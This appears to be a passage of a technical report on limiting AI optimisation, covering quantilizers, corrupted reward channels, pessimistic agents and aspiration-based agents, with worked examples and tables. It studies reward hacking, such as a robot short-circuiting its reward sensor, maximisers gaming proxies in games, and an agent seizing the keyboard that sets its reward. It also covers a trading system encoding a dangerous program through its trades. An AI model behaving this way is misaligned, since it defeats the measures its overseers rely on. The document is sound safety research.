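The agent's absolute gain keeps rising until S = 2,000, but it is a shrinking share of what is possible. An agent that requires 95% of S has no permitted settings once S exceeds 200, and one that requires 75% has none above 1,000. Beyond 2,000, even imitating the baseline exceeds the ceiling, so the agent can stay within it only by not acting.

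The possible harm also grows as the required average approaches the maximum, doubling each time the remaining gap halves. To average 95% of S, the agent has to accept a limit on hidden harm of ten times k. The limit rises to 50 times k for 99% and 500 times k for 99.9%.

How much a smaller q improves the expected gain, relative to the added risk of harm, depends on the shape of the baseline. If gains follow a bell curve, the top 10% average 1.75 standard deviations above the mean, the top 1% average 2.67 and the top 0.1% average 3.37 (own arithmetic). Moving from the top 10% to the top 1% increases the possible harm tenfold and raises the average gain by about 0.9 of a standard deviation. Moving to the top 0.1% increases the possible harm tenfold again but raises the average gain by only 0.7. A small q would improve the gain much more if a few plans in the baseline were vastly better than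 the rest.

When no setting works, a designer can lower the target, tolerate more harm or tell the agent to do nothing. She can also try to reduce k by removing known dangers from the baseline or making the proxy record harms it used to miss. Halving k halves the smallest permitted q. Another option, suggested by Taylor, is to limit the agent's impact only within a restricted domain. According to MIRI, this might capture more of the benefits of maximising without a matching rise in harm. The limit would not apply outside that domain, so the designer would need to know where the serious harms lie.

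### Corrupt rewards

A similar square-root rule appeared in research on reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect rewards. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) studied agents that sometimes observe a higher reward than they have earned. In one example, a household robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the maximum reading, so a robot that maximises its observed reward would stay there.

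Everitt and colleagues first proved that a designer must assume something about the errors. If any reward might be false in any way, every agent's worst-case shortfall is at least half the largest possible one. The robot cannot tell whether the shower's reward or the reward for baking cakes is false. This supports Taylor's use of k, since a designer who cannot bound the hidden costs cannot guarantee that the agent will do well.

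They then assumed that at most a fraction ε of all situations give false rewards. Their quantilising agent explores until it has seen every situation, picks one at random from those with an observed reward of at least δ, and stays there. True rewards run from 0 to 1, and the environment is generous enough that at least a fraction 1 − δ of situations reach any threshold δ. In the worst case, the false situations all pass the threshold and are worth nothing, so the agent's average true reward is at least

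δ(1 − ε/(1 − δ))

The best threshold is δ = 1 − √ε, where ε is the share of situations with false rewards. If that share is one in 1,000, the agent should pick from situations with a reward of at least 0.968, and its average reward falls short of the ideal by at most about 0.06. Under similar conditions, two standard agents, one of them designed to allow for false rewards, could lose almost all of the possible reward.

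In this version, higher stakes matter only if they change the share of false situations. If a more capable robot found new ways to fool its sensor, that share would rise, and the right response would be to lower the threshold.

Everitt and colleagues compare the random choice to shuffling a list before sorting it. Some sorting methods are fast on most lists but very slow on a few, and shuffling protects against someone who supplies one of the slow lists on purpose. Picking at random helps the agent because the false rewards tend to be exactly the ones it prefers. It would achieve nothing if false rewards turned up at random.

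Only some kinds of randomness have this effect. In one of their examples, a single action leads to a good situation and many others lead to a false one with a slightly higher reward. An agent that usually takes the highest-valued action and sometimes picks one at random ends up in the false situation almost every time. A quantilising agent that picks between the two situations, rather than among the actions, reaches the good one half the time.

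Choosing at random among complete policies, which specify what to do in every situation, can fail for a similar reason. There may be countless ways to get in and out of the shower, so all the highest-scoring policies may collect their reward there. In Taylor's terms, a baseline that gives every policy equal probability can have a very high k even if only one situation gives a false reward.

Everitt and colleagues therefore define a more general agent whose candidate policies must get their rewards from different situations. They present it for theoretical purposes only, because it needs extreme amounts of data, memory and computation. *Quantilization*, a page on LessWrong, the online forum where several of these ideas appeared, likewise describes quantilizers as more of a theoretical tool than a design somebody could build.

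### Many decisions in a row

The guarantee covers one decision, but a trading system makes thousands. If an agent quantilizes each decision separately, it can take a particular sequence of n actions up to (1/q)ⁿ times as often as the baseline. With q = 0.5, each decision is at most twice as risky as the baseline's, but a sequence of ten actions can be up to 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times as likely.

The larger factor applies when harm comes from a combination of actions that are harmless on their own. If each action does its own harm regardless of the others, the total expected harm at most doubles, however many decisions there are.

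Taylor imagined a system that buys or sells one share every minute. Another computer happens to record each purchase as a 0 and each sale as a 1, and after a million minutes it runs the resulting file as a program. People buy and sell about equally often, so no single trade looks unusual. But the system could choose a sequence of trades that encodes a dangerous AI program, which human traders would practically never do by chance.

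An agent can avoid this by quantilizing complete plans, but it then gives up much of its gain. Suppose each of ten decisions yields a gain equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. The baseline averages 5 in total. An agent that picks from the top half at every decision averages 7.5, with a worst-case factor of 1,024. One that picks from the top half of all ten-step plans averages only about 5.7, with a factor of 2 (own arithmetic).

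A designer could also choose a larger q for each decision. To keep the worst-case factor at ten, q must be about 0.79 for ten decisions and about 0.998 for 1,000 (own arithmetic). An agent with a long task would therefore do little more than imitate the baseline. This seriously limits the approach at high stakes, because important tasks often involve many connected decisions.

In 2018, the researcher Vanessa Kosoy extended quantilizing to sequences of decisions in which each action affects what happens next. Her agent knows how likely each action is to lead from one situation to another, and a reference policy replaces the baseline. Hidden harm depends on the situations the agent is in, and the total is a sum over time that can give later moments less weight.

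Kosoy showed that the worst case then depends on a single number. For each situation, compare how much of its time the agent spends there with how much the reference policy does, and take the largest ratio, r. The agent chooses the policy with the highest value of

average reward − k × r

Suppose a warehouse robot following the reference policy spends 1% of its time at a loading dock. A policy under which it spends 5% of its time there has a ratio of 5 for the dock. If no other situation has a higher ratio, the robot deducts 5k from that policy's reward. The robot may take quite unfamiliar actions, as long as it does not end up in any situation much more often than it would under the reference policy.

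This removes the exponential factor without turning the agent into an imitator. Kosoy also proved that the best policy need not depend on how the agent reached its current situation, and that a computer can find it in time that grows only moderately with the size of the problem. Unlike an ordinary maximiser, the agent may have to choose partly at random.

Her approach still assumes that the description of a situation includes everything that makes it dangerous. In Taylor's example, a description that covered only the share price would leave out the danger. One that covered the recorded file would include it, but there are 2 to the power of 1,000,000 possible files, far too many situations for any computer to handle.

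### A maximiser with a few bits

In 2021, a writer using the name itaibn0 argued that a quantilizer is for practical purposes a perfect maximiser that has to describe its chosen strategy in log₂(1/q) bits, where a bit is one yes-or-no choice. That is 3.3 bits for q = 0.1, 6.6 for q = 0.01 and about 20 for q = 0.000001.

To see why, imagine a long numbered list of strategies drawn at random from the baseline. One of roughly the first 1/q entries will probably be in the top fraction q. A maximiser can therefore match the quantilizer by giving that entry's number, which takes about log₂(1/q) bits. The converse also holds if strategies are like computer programs and short programs are common in the baseline. A strategy that takes n bits to describe then makes up about 1/2ⁿ of the baseline, so a quantilizer with q near 1/2ⁿ will do at least as well.

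The writer concluded that quantilizers had failed as a safety proposal because MIRI's researchers had already considered controlling an AI system by restricting its inputs and outputs, and had generally found this unsatisfactory.

The equivalence is useful, but it does not support such a strong conclusion. It holds only up to a constant number of extra bits. Ten extra bits would change q by a factor of 1,024, which is a large margin for an agent that is supposed to have only three or four bits. The equivalence also covers only how well the two agents pursue their goal, not how much hidden harm they do.

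The risk of hidden harm depends on the list the maximiser chooses from. If the entries come from careful human behaviour, a maximiser that picks one of N entries can raise the probability of any action by at most a factor of N, the same kind of limit a quantilizer has. If the entries are arbitrary computer programs, a few bits might be enough to pick out a disastrous one. The objection is therefore strongest against a quantilizer with a very small q or a baseline that nobody has reason to trust.

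In the central example, the searcher that ignores hidden cost uses one bit of selection at S = 8 and 6.6 bits at S = 20,000, while the agent that counts both costs levels off at 3.3 bits. Bits add up over repeated decisions, so an agent that uses one bit per decision has used ten after ten decisions.

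## Attempts to set the degree of caution, 2019 to 2023

The designer of a quantilizer has to choose q, and the best choice depends on k, the baseline's average hidden cost, which nobody measures directly. Between 2019 and 2023, several researchers asked what a designer has to know to set an agent's degree of caution, and what happens if she gets it wrong.

### What the proxy can miss

Taylor's guarantee assumes that the proxy overlooks harms but never benefits. Carey worked out which policy has the best guarantee when that assumption fails. In his framework, the true value of an action is its proxy score plus a hidden part, which may be positive or negative. The baseline consists of demonstrations by people, and the designer knows only that the hidden part averages at least −k across them. The best policy then depends on how large the hidden part can be in each direction:

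- If hidden benefits have an upper limit, the agent should quantilize.
- If hidden harms have a limit but hidden benefits do not, it should either maximise the proxy or imitate the demonstrations.
- If neither has a limit, only imitation has any guarantee.

When no hidden benefit exceeds c, a quantilizer's average result is at least

average proxy score − k/q − c(1 − q)/q

If c is zero, this is Taylor's guarantee. A larger c weakens it because hidden benefits can mask hidden harms in the baseline's average.

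Suppose again that proxy gains are equally likely anywhere from 0 to S = 200, and that k = 1. By this report's own calculation, the best q is now √(2(k + c)/S), capped at 1, so the agent should stay closer to the baseline when larger hidden benefits are possible.

| Largest hidden benefit (c) | Best q | Guaranteed result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 180 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 163 |
| 15 | 0.4 | 135 |
| 99 or more | 1 | 99 |

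A designer who assumes there are no hidden benefits sets q at 0.1. If c is really 15, she guarantees only 45 instead of 135, by this report's arithmetic. Increasing S, k and c by the same factor still makes no difference.

In the second case, hidden harms cannot exceed c but hidden benefits have no limit. A maximiser is guaranteed at least the highest proxy score minus c, and an imitator is guaranteed at least the baseline's average score minus k. Carey proves that no other policy can guarantee more than the better of these two. A quantilizer never takes the lower-ranked actions, and the hidden benefits that kept the baseline's average up may all come from those actions. It can therefore lose the full c, as the maximiser can, while having a lower proxy score.

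In the example, the maximiser guarantees 200 − c, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 guarantees 190 − c and an imitator guarantees 99. The designer should therefore maximise if c is below 101 and imitate if it is above, so a small change in her estimate can switch her from one to the other. If she thinks the worst possible harm is 90 and it is really 1,000, her maximiser could end up with −800 (own arithmetic).

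When harms and benefits are both unlimited, every policy except imitation is unsafe in the worst case. Any other policy takes some action more often than people do and another less often. The first action could have an enormous hidden harm and the second an enormous hidden benefit. These could cancel out in the demonstrations but not in the agent's behaviour.

Carey also found a fault in a common compromise, in which the agent picks the single action with the best weighted sum of proxy score and resemblance to the demonstrations. If people choose equally often among 1,000 similar actions, an agent that always takes one of them takes it 1,000 times as often as they do. The harm this can do grows without limit as the number of possible actions increases, even if the chosen action looks ordinary.

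For a narrow task, it may be reasonable to assume that the proxy misses no large benefits. Carey thought that a system with a broad, autonomous task fits the third case better, because its actions could have very good or very bad effects that the score leaves out. If so, the theory supports only imitation for the systems with the most at stake, unless the designer has an independent reason to rule out large hidden benefits.

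### Tests in three games

Carey tested quantilizing in three simulated tasks. In Mountain Car, a car between two hills has to reach a finish line quickly. In Hopper, a simulated robot has to stay up and move forward. In Video Pinball, an Atari game, Carey penalised one trick. In each task, the agents received only a proxy for the true score.

| Task | Proxy | What the maximiser did | Demonstrations | Top 1% (own arithmetic) |
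|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | Distance to the right | Stayed on the right-hand hill | 901 | 9 |
| Hopper | Average forward lean | Leaned forward and fell over | 3,835 | 38 |
| Video Pinball | Score in the game | Trapped the ball between two bumpers, where it kept bouncing | 380 | 4 |

Carey built each quantilizer by training a neural network to imitate the top fraction q of the demonstrations. He compared the quantilizers with a network that imitated all the demonstrations and with a reinforcement learning agent that maximised the proxy. He ran the quantilizers with five random seeds, which control the chance element in training.

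The maximisers gamed the proxy in all three tasks and had worse true scores than the quantilizers. In Hopper, the quantilizer with q = 0.01 also did substantially better than the imitator, but those with a larger q did not. In the other two tasks, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than the imitator.

The Hopper result probably depends heavily on the choice of proxy. Leaning forward correlated with good performance in the human demonstrations, so the demonstrations with the most lean were also better than average. Imitating them improved the true score, whereas maximising lean made the robot fall, which is the pattern quantilizing is meant to exploit.

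Only Video Pinball met the conditions for the theoretical guarantee, because its hidden part could only be a penalty. Quantilizing still failed to beat imitation there, but this is consistent with the theorem, which compares worst cases and assumes an exact quantilizer. Carey noted that his agents had only a sample of the baseline and learned to approximate the best part of it. In Pinball, a smaller q did not clearly raise even the proxy score, so the networks may not have learned to quantilize.

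It is also unclear which values of q Carey tested. The description of the method gives a range of 0.125 to 0.5, but the results figure lists 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.01. Quantilizing clearly beat imitation only at q = 0.01, which is outside the first range. Carey chose the values by hand rather than calculating them from k, and he did not vary the stakes. The tests therefore provide some evidence that quantilizing is safer than maximising a bad proxy, but none about how to choose q.

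### Armstrong's objection

Armstrong argued in *“How conservative” should the partial maximisers be?* (2020) that there is no principled way to make this choice. Designers know roughly how an agent behaves when q is near zero or equal to 1, but not how it behaves in between.

Armstrong imagined two curves of true performance against q. In one, performance collapses as soon as q falls below a fairly high value. In the other, q can go much lower before anything goes wrong. A value of q that works well on the second curve could be disastrous on the first, and a designer may not know which curve she faces. The curve could also have several peaks.

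The agent ranks its options by their proxy scores, and the danger comes from whatever the proxy leaves out, so the scores may rise smoothly past the point where true performance collapses. This counts against a reader's suggestion that a dangerous drop should show up as a large gap in the scores.

The formula for the best q in the central example partly answers Armstrong's objection. A designer who knows k can bound the expected damage at any setting by k/q, wherever the collapse occurs. She does not need to know the curve, though her agent may be more cautious than necessary. Without a credible value for k, she has no such bound, and the objection still applies.

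He made the same complaint about agents that are cautious because they assume the worst. Suppose an AI system unexpectedly finds a red button connected to nuclear weapons. Whether it should press the button depends on whether the button starts a launch or cancels one. Making the system more cautious in general does not settle whether it should press the button, because either choice could be the catastrophic one.

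The button is an example of Carey's third case, since its hidden effect could be enormously good or bad. If 1% of people would press it, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 might press it 10% of the time or never, depending on how highly the proxy ranks pressing it (own arithmetic). Pressing it 10% of the time is much worse than imitating people if the button starts a launch, and never pressing it is slightly worse if the button cancels one.

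### The pessimistic agent

The cautious agent that Armstrong had in mind comes from *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, in which Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter design an agent that learns from rewards and can ask a mentor for help. It has a large collection of world-models, each of which predicts what the agent will observe and what reward it will receive after any series of actions. At every step, the agent does the following:

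1. It updates the probability of each world-model in light of what it has observed.
2. It takes the most probable models, in order, until their combined probability exceeds a level β, such as 95%.
3. For each plan, it calculates the expected future reward in each of these models and keeps the lowest figure.
4. It selects the plan whose lowest figure is highest.
5. It picks a world-model and a model of the mentor at random, according to their probabilities, and estimates how well the mentor would do. If that estimate beats its own plan's worst case by a random margin, or if the worst case is zero, the mentor acts instead.

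As an invented example, suppose the agent gives one world-model a probability of 98% and another 2%. A familiar plan scores 0.6 in both. A new plan scores 0.9 in the first model and 0 in the second.

| Pessimism (β) | Models considered | Worst case, familiar plan | Worst case, new plan | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | First only | 0.6 | 0.9 | New plan |
| 0.99 | Both | 0.6 | 0 | Familiar plan |

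The size of the disaster doesn't affect which models the agent considers. With β = 0.95, the agent ignores the second model whether that model predicts a broken vase or a nuclear war, and with β = 0.99 it rejects the new plan in both cases. Rewards in Cohen and Hutter's design run from 0 to 1, so a designer who expects higher stakes has to raise β herself.

The main theorem gives some guidance on how cautious to make the agent. For any event that has never happened, such as a particular catastrophe, the true model of the world has a twin that makes the same predictions until the event happens and then predicts zero reward forever. No observation before the event can distinguish the two. As long as the agent still considers the twin, any plan that causes the event has a worst case of zero, so the agent chooses another plan or hands over to the mentor.

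The twin might drop out if misleading evidence made the true model look improbable, but this is unlikely. The chance that the true model's probability ever falls to one hundredth of its starting value is at most one in 100. If w is the twin's starting probability, the chance that the agent is ever the first to cause the event is at most

(1 − β)/w

The designer can leave the catastrophe undefined as long as she has an upper limit on how much computation it would take to recognise it. She needs this limit because the agent's world-models must be complex enough to include the twin.

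If w is one in a million and the designer accepts a 1% chance of failure, β has to be at least 0.99999999. For a catastrophe ten times as bad, she has to make 1 − β ten times smaller to keep the same limit on expected harm (own arithmetic). She can therefore account for the stakes by adjusting the risk she accepts. But w would be very hard to estimate, and if she overestimates it, she gets less protection than she thinks. The guarantee also requires the agent's models to include the true world.

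A period in which the mentor makes all the decisions could help. Cohen and Hutter point out that the agent would then assign a higher probability to the true model when it starts acting on its own, and the twin's probability would rise as well.

Strong pessimism may leave the agent with little to do. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as its mentor and asks for help less and less often, but they do not bound how long this takes. They argue informally that it could do better than a human mentor, because an agent with β = 0.99 should act on any pattern it is 99% sure is real, and they suspect people often miss such patterns. By the same reasoning, an agent with β = 0.99999999 would have to be almost completely certain before it relied on anything new.

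In an online summary, also called *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen wrote that it was unclear how useful the agent would be at a level of pessimism that people could trust. He thought that in practice a much lower level might prevent some of the worst behaviour. For example, an agent might have one theory that its reward depends on whether its operators are satisfied, and another that its reward depends on which keys someone presses on a certain keyboard. Under the second theory, the agent could gain by seizing the keyboard. But if it also considers the first theory, the worst case of that plan is a low reward, because its operators would not be satisfied.

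No computer could run the full design. Cohen suggested an approximation in which an adversary looks for a simple world-model that fits past observations but makes the agent's plan look bad. It is an open question whether the safety result would hold under such an approximation.

A sufficiently pessimistic agent would probably respond to Armstrong's red button by calling the mentor. If it considers one model in which pressing the button causes a war and another in which not pressing it does, every plan has a worst-case value of zero. Calling the mentor is sensible if the mentor knows what the button does and can act in time. A reader of Cohen's summary objected that such an agent would never take extreme action, even in extreme circumstances. It can still let the mentor act, but without a mentor it would have no basis for choosing.

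### Measuring the proxy's error

In 2023, Jeremy Gillen proposed calculating the degree of caution from measurements of the proxy's accuracy. His agent uses examples that people have rated to learn a probability distribution over each plan's true value, rather than a single score.

Designers can test these predictions on rated examples held back from training. The test measures surprise, which is high when the agent gave the true value a low probability. Suppose that surprise is adjusted so that it is never negative, and that the agent's average surprise on ordinary plans is at most B. The quantilizer inequality then applies to surprise as it does to hidden harm, so the agent's average surprise on the plans it chooses is at most B/q.

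Many assignments of true values to plans are compatible with this limit. The agent looks for the mixture of plans with the best average result under the worst such assignment. Moving further from the baseline brings higher estimates but also weakens the limit, and the best balance between the two determines q. If the tests show that the predictions are more accurate, the agent can safely optimise harder.

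Taylor's simpler limit, on the average distance between proxy and true value, always leads to a quantilizer. Because Gillen's version accounts for how uncertain each estimate is, it can lead the agent to leave out the highest-scoring plans. A simplified example shows the difference (own arithmetic).

| Plan | Estimated value | Standard deviation | Value if the estimate is 20 too high | Value if it is two standard deviations too high |
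|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairly ambitious | 60 | 5 | 40 | 50 |
| Extreme | 70 | 30 | 50 | 10 |

If every estimate could be wrong by the same amount, the agent would still prefer the extreme plan. If the agent's errors are larger where it is less certain, the fairly ambitious plan is better. The estimate for the extreme plan is likely to be less certain because people have usually rated few plans like it.

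This answers Armstrong directly by giving designers a procedure for setting q, but the difficulty is now in getting accurate ratings. If raters miss a harm, it does not count as an error, so the measured limit will be too low and the agent will optimise too hard. Rare harms cause a similar problem. If one in 10,000 ordinary plans is disastrous, a test on 1,000 plans will find no disastrous plan about 90% of the time, yet a quantilizer with q = 0.01 could choose one as often as once in 100 decisions (own arithmetic).

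Gillen's true values run from 0 to 1, so a change of scale does not affect q. Higher stakes would matter only if they made the agent's predictions less accurate. A designer might reasonably want more evidence before a more important decision, but she would have to add that requirement herself.

Limits of this kind can also be very loose. Gillen cited a calculation that guaranteed that a program for reading handwritten digits had an error rate of at most about 16%, when its true rate was probably about 1.8%. A loose limit makes the agent more cautious than it needs to be, and Gillen expected people to be tempted to bypass the restriction.

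Later methods also measure risk before deciding how far an agent may depart from safe behaviour. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) starts from a policy known to be safe enough and caps the agent's probability of taking any action at a multiple of that policy's. It sets the multiple using measured losses and returns to the safe policy if no higher multiple keeps the risk within tolerance. *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning* (2026) controls the chance that the expected loss exceeds a tolerance, rather than only its average. In both methods, people choose the tolerance and supply the safe policy. If possible losses grow and the tolerance stays the same, the agent may depart less, but neither method accounts for harm that nobody records as a loss.

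### Caution as ordinary uncertainty

Cohen and Hutter's agent and Gillen's agent both prepare for a worst case. In *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart*, Armstrong argued that this should be unnecessary, because a designer with a good reason to think a worst-case rule would help can put that reason into the agent's probabilities and values and let it maximise expected value.

In the example with two world-models, the new plan is worth 0.882 on average if the second model predicts a reward of zero, so an expected-value maximiser prefers it to the familiar plan, worth 0.6. If the second model instead predicts a loss, the agent switches to the familiar plan once that loss exceeds about 14 (own arithmetic). The size of the disaster now affects the decision directly, so the agent becomes more cautious without anyone adjusting β.

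Armstrong's own example concerns features of the world that may be essential, such as the existence of conscious minds. One of 1,000 such features is essential, but the agent does not know which. An expected-value maximiser counts the loss of any one feature as a 0.1% loss of everything else it values, whereas a worst-case agent counts it as a total loss, because that feature might be the essential one. If one feature has already failed, the worst-case agent would give up nearly everything else for a tiny chance of restoring it. Armstrong concluded that ignoring the odds could lead to far greater losses than weighing them.

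He did not claim that this solves every problem. An agent that leaves out an important feature will still sacrifice it, and one that treats an essential feature as merely desirable can make a similar mistake. But he thought moderate errors in the number of essential features would usually do little damage.

The probabilities matter more when a possible loss is very large. Suppose the loss in the second world-model is 100 and its true probability is 2%. An agent that estimates this probability as 0.2% takes the new plan, whose true average value is about −1.1, instead of the familiar plan worth 0.6 (own arithmetic). Higher stakes make an expected-value maximiser more cautious, but also more dependent on probabilities that it may have little evidence for.

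In *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* (2019), Abram Demski had already questioned whether uncertainty was enough protection. He argued that a weighted mixture of imperfect goals is still an imperfect goal, and will probably fail if an agent optimises it hard enough. The mixture also gives the agent only a weak reason to protect every goal in it. If the true goal has a weight of 40% and several wrong ones share the rest, a plan that scores 0 on the true goal and 10 on the wrong ones averages 6. It beats a plan that scores 5 on all of them (own arithmetic).

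Armstrong replied in the comments that this happens when the true goal rises and falls roughly in proportion to resources. If people's values include steep losses when something essential disappears, the mixture will reflect them. In the example, if the true goal scored the first plan at −10, the average would fall to 2 and the agent would choose the balanced plan. The reply works only if the designer knows the loss would be steep and has included it.

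Demski's other objection is about where the probabilities come from. Bayesian methods usually offer strong guarantees only if at least one hypothesis is true, but an agent is a small part of a world much more complicated than any model it can hold. He also noted that a quantilizer may optimise harder when it is more certain about the goal, and doubted that uncertainty, however carefully represented, could ever justify unlimited optimisation.

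Gillen and a team at AI Safety Camp, a research programme, examined both positions in the *AISC team report* of 2023. They found that an agent with ideal beliefs should always maximise expected value, which does not always mean choosing the plan with the highest score. In one of their simulations, each plan's score contained a random error, and some errors were much larger than others. Plans with moderately high scores tended to have high true values. Plans with extremely high scores were barely better than average, because those scores usually came from large errors.

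For example, suppose that true values are equally likely anywhere from 0 to 100, and that the proxy gives 99 plans in 100 their true value and the rest a random score between 0 and 1,000. A plan with a score of 100 is then worth about 99.9 on average, and one with a score of 1,000 is worth 50 on average (own arithmetic). An agent that knows how the errors arise chooses the first plan, while one that believes every score chooses the second.

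Real agents do not have ideal beliefs. In another simulation, the team found that inaccurate beliefs about the errors could make Goodhart's law apply again, because the agent's estimate of the true value becomes a new proxy. The agent could also form beliefs about how reliable that estimate is, but those might be wrong too. The team doubted that adding more levels of belief would help, and saw limits on optimisation as a possible alternative.

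There is also a situation in which a worst-case rule is correct. A reader of Armstrong's post described a driver who has to cross an area where an opponent has laid landmines. If there are two equally good roads and one mine, an opponent who can predict the driver's route will always put the mine on it, but a driver who tosses a coin will meet it only half the time. The driver can arrive at the coin toss by asking which policy does best against the worst placement. She doesn't have to estimate where the mine is, as long as she knows that someone is trying to put it in her way.

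Most proxies have no opponent behind them, but their errors tend to lie exactly where the agent looks, as with the false rewards that Everitt and colleagues studied. The harder it searches, the more its position resembles the driver's, and the stronger the case for a limit that does not depend on predicting where the errors are.

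## Aspiration-based agents, 2023 to 2026

Quantilizers and pessimistic agents still pursue a high score, within limits. In 2023, Jobst Heitzig, a mathematician at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, began working with students and volunteers on agents that instead try to meet a given target or stay within a given range. The researchers call this target or range an aspiration, and their project is named SatisfIA. For example, a system that manages the climate might have to keep global warming between zero and two degrees without reducing the world's GDP.

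Unlike an expected-utility satisficer, an agent that must average nine paperclips fails if it averages a million. But like Armstrong's 2017 agent, it could reach its target by giving an extreme plan a small probability. Heitzig's group tries to avoid such plans by adding a second stage, in which the agent uses safety criteria to choose among the plans that meet the target.

### From a target to an action

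*Formal framework, basic algorithm* (Heitzig, Dima and Fischer, 2024) uses the example of a household robot that shops for apples. The household eats 21 apples a week and wants five in reserve, so if it has three left, it sends the robot out for 23. The robot has to buy 23 on average.

Before it acts, the robot calculates the lowest and highest totals it could achieve on average from each situation and after each action. It starts from the end of the task and works backwards. At each step, it then does the following:

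1. It gives every action a target of its own. This is the current target if the action can still achieve it on average, and otherwise the nearest total that the action can achieve.
2. It picks two candidate actions, one whose target is no higher than the current target and one whose target is no lower.
3. It chooses between them at random, with probabilities that make their two targets average out to the current one.
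4. It carries out the action and sees what happens. If the action's target lay a quarter of the way up the action's range, the new target lies a quarter of the way up the range of the new situation.

In a small version of the task, the robot can walk to the market, take a bus or stay at home. The bus is late a third of the time, in which case the robot comes home with nothing. At the market, it has to buy one or two packs of three apples. Suppose its target is 2.5 apples.

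| Action | Lowest average | Highest average | Action's target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| Take the bus | 2 | 4 | 2.5 |
| Stay at home | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the candidate actions are walking and staying at home, the robot walks with probability 5/6, because 5/6 of 3 is 2.5. At the market it buys one pack.

If the bus is one of the candidates, the robot always takes it, because the bus alone can achieve the target of 2.5. This target is a quarter of the way from 2 to 4, so if the robot reaches the market, its new target is 3.75, a quarter of the way from 3 to 6. It meets this by buying one pack three-quarters of the time and two packs otherwise. Since it reaches the market two-thirds of the time, it again averages 2.5.

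The robot could hit any attainable target more simply by tossing a weighted coin once and then either maximising or minimising the number of apples for the rest of the task. The next table compares the results (own arithmetic).

| Method | No apples | 3 apples | 6 apples | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walk or stay at home | 17% | 83% | 0% | 1.1 |
| Take the bus | 33% | 50% | 17% | 2.1 |
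| Maximise or minimise | 58% | 0% | 42% | 3.0 |

All three methods yield 2.5 apples on average. The difference hardly matters with apples, but Heitzig and colleagues point out that an agent told to restore the pre-industrial average temperature could use the last method to gamble between an ice age and a runaway greenhouse effect.

Keeping each action's target as close as possible to the current one reduces this variation. Suppose an agent can buy one apple or none on each of two days and has a target of one apple in total. If it keeps its target, it buys exactly one. If it instead places every action's target at the same relative position in that action's range, it tosses a coin each day and gets zero or two apples half the time.

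People can also give the agent a range, such as an average of 2.5 to 3.5 apples for the household. For each action, the robot shifts this interval until it fits what the action can achieve, and shrinks it if necessary. Walking then gets an interval of 3 to 4, and staying at home gets zero. If the robot walks six times in seven, its average lies between about 2.6 and 3.4, within the original range (own arithmetic). An action's interval may never be wider than the current one, because a mixture of actions could then miss the range.

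### The guarantee

Heitzig and colleagues prove that the agent's average total exactly equals its target if the target lies between the lowest and highest average totals the agent could achieve from the start, and if the agent's world-model gives the correct probability of every result of every action.

The proof works backwards from the end of the task. In each situation, the agent chooses among actions with probabilities that make their targets average to the current target. After each action, it moves every target to the same relative position in its new range, so the new targets, plus what the agent has just gained, average to the action's target. Therefore, if the agent meets its targets in all later situations, it also meets its target in the present one.

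The proof covers tasks with finitely many situations in which the agent never returns to an earlier one, although the argument should extend to other tasks. It also assumes that the agent can observe everything relevant. Errors in the model cause errors in the result. For example, if the bus actually arrives only half the time, the robot that takes it averages about 1.9 apples instead of 2.5 (own calculation).

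The guarantee covers only what the agent measures. Unlike a quantilizer's guarantee, it places no limit on hidden harm.

### Several measures at once

Setting limits on several measures is one way to include more of what people care about. Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024), in *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*, give the example of buying ten apples or oranges in any combination for at most one euro each. Whoever sets the task decides which combinations of averages are acceptable, and the agent has to achieve one of them without ever adding the measures up into a single score.

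With one measure, the attainable averages form an interval from the minimiser's average to the maximiser's. With two, they can form a complicated shape with many corners. The agent approximates this shape by a triangle whose corners are the average results of three reference policies. In general, it needs one more reference policy than there are measures. The triangle covers only part of what is attainable, but if an acceptable combination is attainable, some choice of reference policies gives a triangle that includes it.

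The agent then shifts and shrinks the acceptable region to fit inside each action's triangle. It picks one candidate action freely from all those available, and one for each corner of the triangle to correct the average if the free choice would move it outside the acceptable region. It then gives the free choice the highest probability that keeps the average inside that region.

Shrinking the region quickly leaves more freedom in the next choice but less in later ones. The designer can control this with a schedule.

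The computation at each step grows in proportion to the number of available actions, and moderately with the number of measures. Dima and colleagues could not prove how long it takes to find suitable reference policies. In their tests on small random environments, the average number of attempts appeared to grow in proportion to the number of measures.

The measures can also be the probabilities of particular events, so a designer can state both demands of high stakes directly. Suppose she wants at least a 90% chance of success and at most a 1% chance of serious harm. A cautious plan succeeds 80% of the time and does serious harm 0.1% of the time, while a bold plan succeeds 99% of the time and does serious harm 2% of the time. The agent would have to choose the bold plan at least 53% of the time to reach 90% success, but at most 47% of the time to keep serious harm within 1%, so no mixture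 of the two plans meets both demands. If she lowers the required success to 88%, the agent can meet both by choosing the bold plan with any probability between about 42% and 47% (own arithmetic).

The agent can discover this conflict before it acts and report that the task is impossible, but only if someone has included the harm among the measures.

### Choosing among acceptable plans

A maximiser usually has only one best plan, or a few equivalent ones, but many plans can meet a target. Heitzig's group wants the agent to use this freedom to act more safely, even with respect to harms that its targets leave out. Dima and colleagues suggest several criteria for choosing candidate actions:

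- The agent can prefer actions that make its results vary less.
- It can stay close to a default policy, such as one learned from people. Its distance from that policy is measured by KL divergence, an average measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another.
- It can avoid situations with a high disordering potential, from which it could make the future very unpredictable through a fault or on purpose.

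Another suggestion from the group is that the world at the end of the task should resemble the world at the beginning.

If every action has a certain result, the disordering potential depends only on the number of different futures the agent could bring about. A situation with 1,024 possible futures has a potential of 10 bits, and one with two has 1 bit (own arithmetic). Avoiding high values counteracts the tendency to keep options open that Turner and Tadepalli found in satisficers. But in their Pac-Man example, going right leaves two possible futures and running into the ghost leaves one, so an agent using this criterion would favour death. A designer may welcome that if death represents letting people switch the agent off, but not if it represents a patient's death.

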